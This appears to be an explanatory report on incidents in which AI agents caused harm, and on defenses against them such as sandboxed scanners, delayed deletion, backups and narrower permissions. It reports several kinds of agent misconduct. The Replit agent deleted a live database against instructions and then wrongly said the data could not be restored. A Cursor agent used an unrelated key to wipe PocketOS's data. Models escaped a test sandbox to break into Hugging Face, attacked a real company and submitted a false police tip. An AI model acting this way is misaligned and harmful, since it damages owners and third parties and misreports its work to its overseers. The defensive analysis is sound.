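A cooldown helps only if somebody examines new versions in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, some of whom might not have looked at the new version if they had all been waiting three days to install it. Security companies' scanners would still examine it immediately, but they might miss malware that did nothing suspicious for the first four days.

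### Reviewers that run what they inspect

Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran mlflow-ui belonged to security companies, which install new packages to see what they do. One company's scanner had real access keys that the package could reach. The agent took the keys and used them to open the company's live database. Anthropic thinks the scanner had treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

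PyPI's quick quarantine did not disable keys that had already been taken. Anthropic began notifying the affected organizations on July 27, nine days after the upload. Its July report covered three organizations. Anthropic had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed an intrusion. The security company's keys could have kept working for those nine days unless it happened to change them.

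A scanner could avoid this danger by reading the code without running it, but it would detect less. The second program that mlflow-ui downloaded wasn't in the uploaded files, so a scanner that only read those files couldn't have examined it directly. Cutting off the scanner's internet connection would prevent the theft, but it would also block the download of the second program, leaving the scanner unable to examine it.

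It is better to run the package on a temporary machine that holds no real keys and can't reach the company's other systems. The student who tested the malicious code at myNetwork took much the same precaution. The company can also leave a fake key on the machine and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. If the package steals that key, the company learns of the theft without losing anything.

Open-source projects face the same problem when their automated checks run a stranger's pull request. In February 2026 an automated account opened pull requests in several projects whose checks then ran its code, in some cases where the code could access the project's own keys. No maintainer had to merge the code, because the projects had in effect already accepted it by setting up their checks to run for any submitter.

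Projects are vulnerable partly because of how they start their checks. On GitHub, a project can set a workflow to run with the project's own privileges when an outsider opens a pull request. This is useful for harmless jobs such as adding a label, but dangerous if the workflow also runs the outsider's code. PyPI advises projects to avoid this trigger altogether. It also warns that attackers have hidden commands in pull request titles, and that some workflows copy these titles into a command without checking them.

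Projects can protect their keys by running outsiders' code in a job that has no keys. For uploads to PyPI, they can replace a permanent key with a credential that expires soon after the release, and require a maintainer to approve each release. The attack on LiteLLM shows why permanent keys are risky. PyPI traces it to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised, which exposed the key for uploading new versions of LiteLLM.

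### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the same day as the PyPI upload, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there to say it might have information about one of the cases.

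The site's spam filter kept the message from detectives, but it probably didn't detect that the tip was false. Spam filters usually look for signs such as suspicious links, repeated text or a form completed faster than a person could type, none of which shows whether the sender knows anything about a murder. If the filter blocked the message because the typing looked automated, it may catch other agents too, but it may also discard a true tip from a witness who asked an agent to fill in the form. If it blocked the message because of an odd phrase, the next false tip could reach a detective.

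One message isn't enough to tell which of these happened. The police could find out by submitting a batch of realistic tips through the form, some typed by people and some entered by agents, and counting how many of each get through. They would need to check the wrongly rejected tips as carefully as the wrongly accepted ones, because an unsolved case may depend on a single witness.

The filter also didn't identify who had sent the tip. The police learned that only when Anthropic contacted them 81 days later. The delay did them little harm because nobody had acted on the message. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent much of that time on a false lead, or questioned someone because of it.

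### Deleted databases

An agent that can log in to a live system may not have to submit anything for approval. A database normally runs any command its user has permission to run, and it cannot check whether the owner wanted that command.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a coding platform. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

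Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing at the database enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent that can reach only a development database can't delete the live data, even if it ignores its instructions.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a separate test environment, but its coding agent acted outside it. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account of what happened in April 2026. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the program Cursor, hit a problem with login details while working on a test system. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Crane had created the key to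 manage web addresses and hadn't known that it could also delete data.

The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups with the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest separate copy Crane could find was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no current record of their bookings.

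Railway later restored the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that deletions made through Railway's website took effect only after a delay, but the agent had used an older route without one. Railway has since added the delay to that route. Like PyPI's quarantine, a delayed deletion takes something out of use immediately but leaves time for someone to reverse it. It may also be more reliable than a permission prompt, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when prompted.

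### Amazon's outages and its sign-off rule

Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to the company's outages. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that part of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

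Amazon blamed user error. It said that an engineer had broader access than intended, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the outage had affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can make a bad choice and also have too much access. Under either account, narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. Amazon said it had since started requiring review by a colleague for access to live systems.

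The disagreement over Amazon's shopping site is harder to settle. The site had several outages around March 2026, one lasting nearly six hours. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal briefing had listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. It also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal document.

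If Amazon is right, a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes might have missed this problem. An engineer who asks an AI for advice and then makes the change by hand may not think of the change as AI-assisted. The engineer also has a reason not to mention the AI, which is to avoid waiting for a senior colleague. A rule based on how many customers a change could affect would apply whether or not the engineer had used AI, so they couldn't avoid it by hiding that they had.

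The rule could also create a queue, as a similar rule did for a junior engineer in Chen and Stratton's study. Senior engineers at Amazon might instead approve changes without reading them closely, which would shorten the queue but defeat the rule's purpose. Amazon could test the rule by comparing outages and waiting times across teams that adopted it on different dates.

### Intrusions that pass no acceptance point

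Better review can't stop an agent that doesn't submit its actions for review. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Willison (2026) writes in *30th July 2026* that the aim was to get the answers to the test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face received no request for access, so nobody there had a chance to refuse it.

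Anthropic's review of its own tests found similar break-ins. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. Each time, the model recognized that the company was real but continued. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic adds that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques.

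In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age.

Ordinary computer security defends against such intrusions through measures such as strong passwords, prompt updates and monitoring for unusual activity. It matters even to an organization that reviews every submission carefully, because an attack can begin at an acceptance point and continue elsewhere. The mlflow-ui attack, for example, started as an upload that anyone could inspect and ended with stolen keys inside a company's database.

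### Checking first, removing quickly or restoring

These incidents give some idea of when each defense is enough, although they include only cases that somebody noticed.

| Case | Time to detection | Harm in between | What recovery could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlflow-ui | Within 18 minutes for the package; nine days before Anthropic began notifying victims | 15 systems ran it; the agent opened one company's database | New keys; no way to take back copied data |
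| LiteLLM | 79 minutes to the first report; 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine | More than 119,000 downloads | New passwords and keys for affected users |
| Philadelphia tip | Filtered before detectives saw it; 81 days to identify the sender | None known | Nothing to undo |
| Replit | Soon after the deletion | Live records missing | Data restored by rollback |
| PocketOS | Soon after the deletion | Current bookings missing | Data restored by the hosting company |
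| Medicare portal | About three months before the government knew | Unauthorized access | No way to undo the access |

Quick removal works best when harm builds up gradually. If PyPI had removed LiteLLM sooner, each minute saved would have prevented nearly 800 downloads on average. Quick removal couldn't have helped much at PocketOS, where an agent did all the damage in nine seconds, before anyone noticed. Backups are more useful in such cases because a restored record is as good as the original. But backups can't make stolen data secret again, however soon someone detects the theft.

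Checking code before it runs therefore protects against theft much better than checking it afterwards, but it takes a lot of work if people do it. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 125 hours a day, or 16 eight-hour shifts. That doesn't include new versions of existing projects, which is how the malware in LiteLLM arrived, and ten minutes might not be enough to find well-hidden malware. Automatic scanning followed by a short delay would take far less work, provided the scanners don't hold anything worth stealing.

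An easier way for an owner to prepare for deletions is to keep a recent backup where the agent's login details don't work, and to practice restoring it. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, but neither knew at first that they could.
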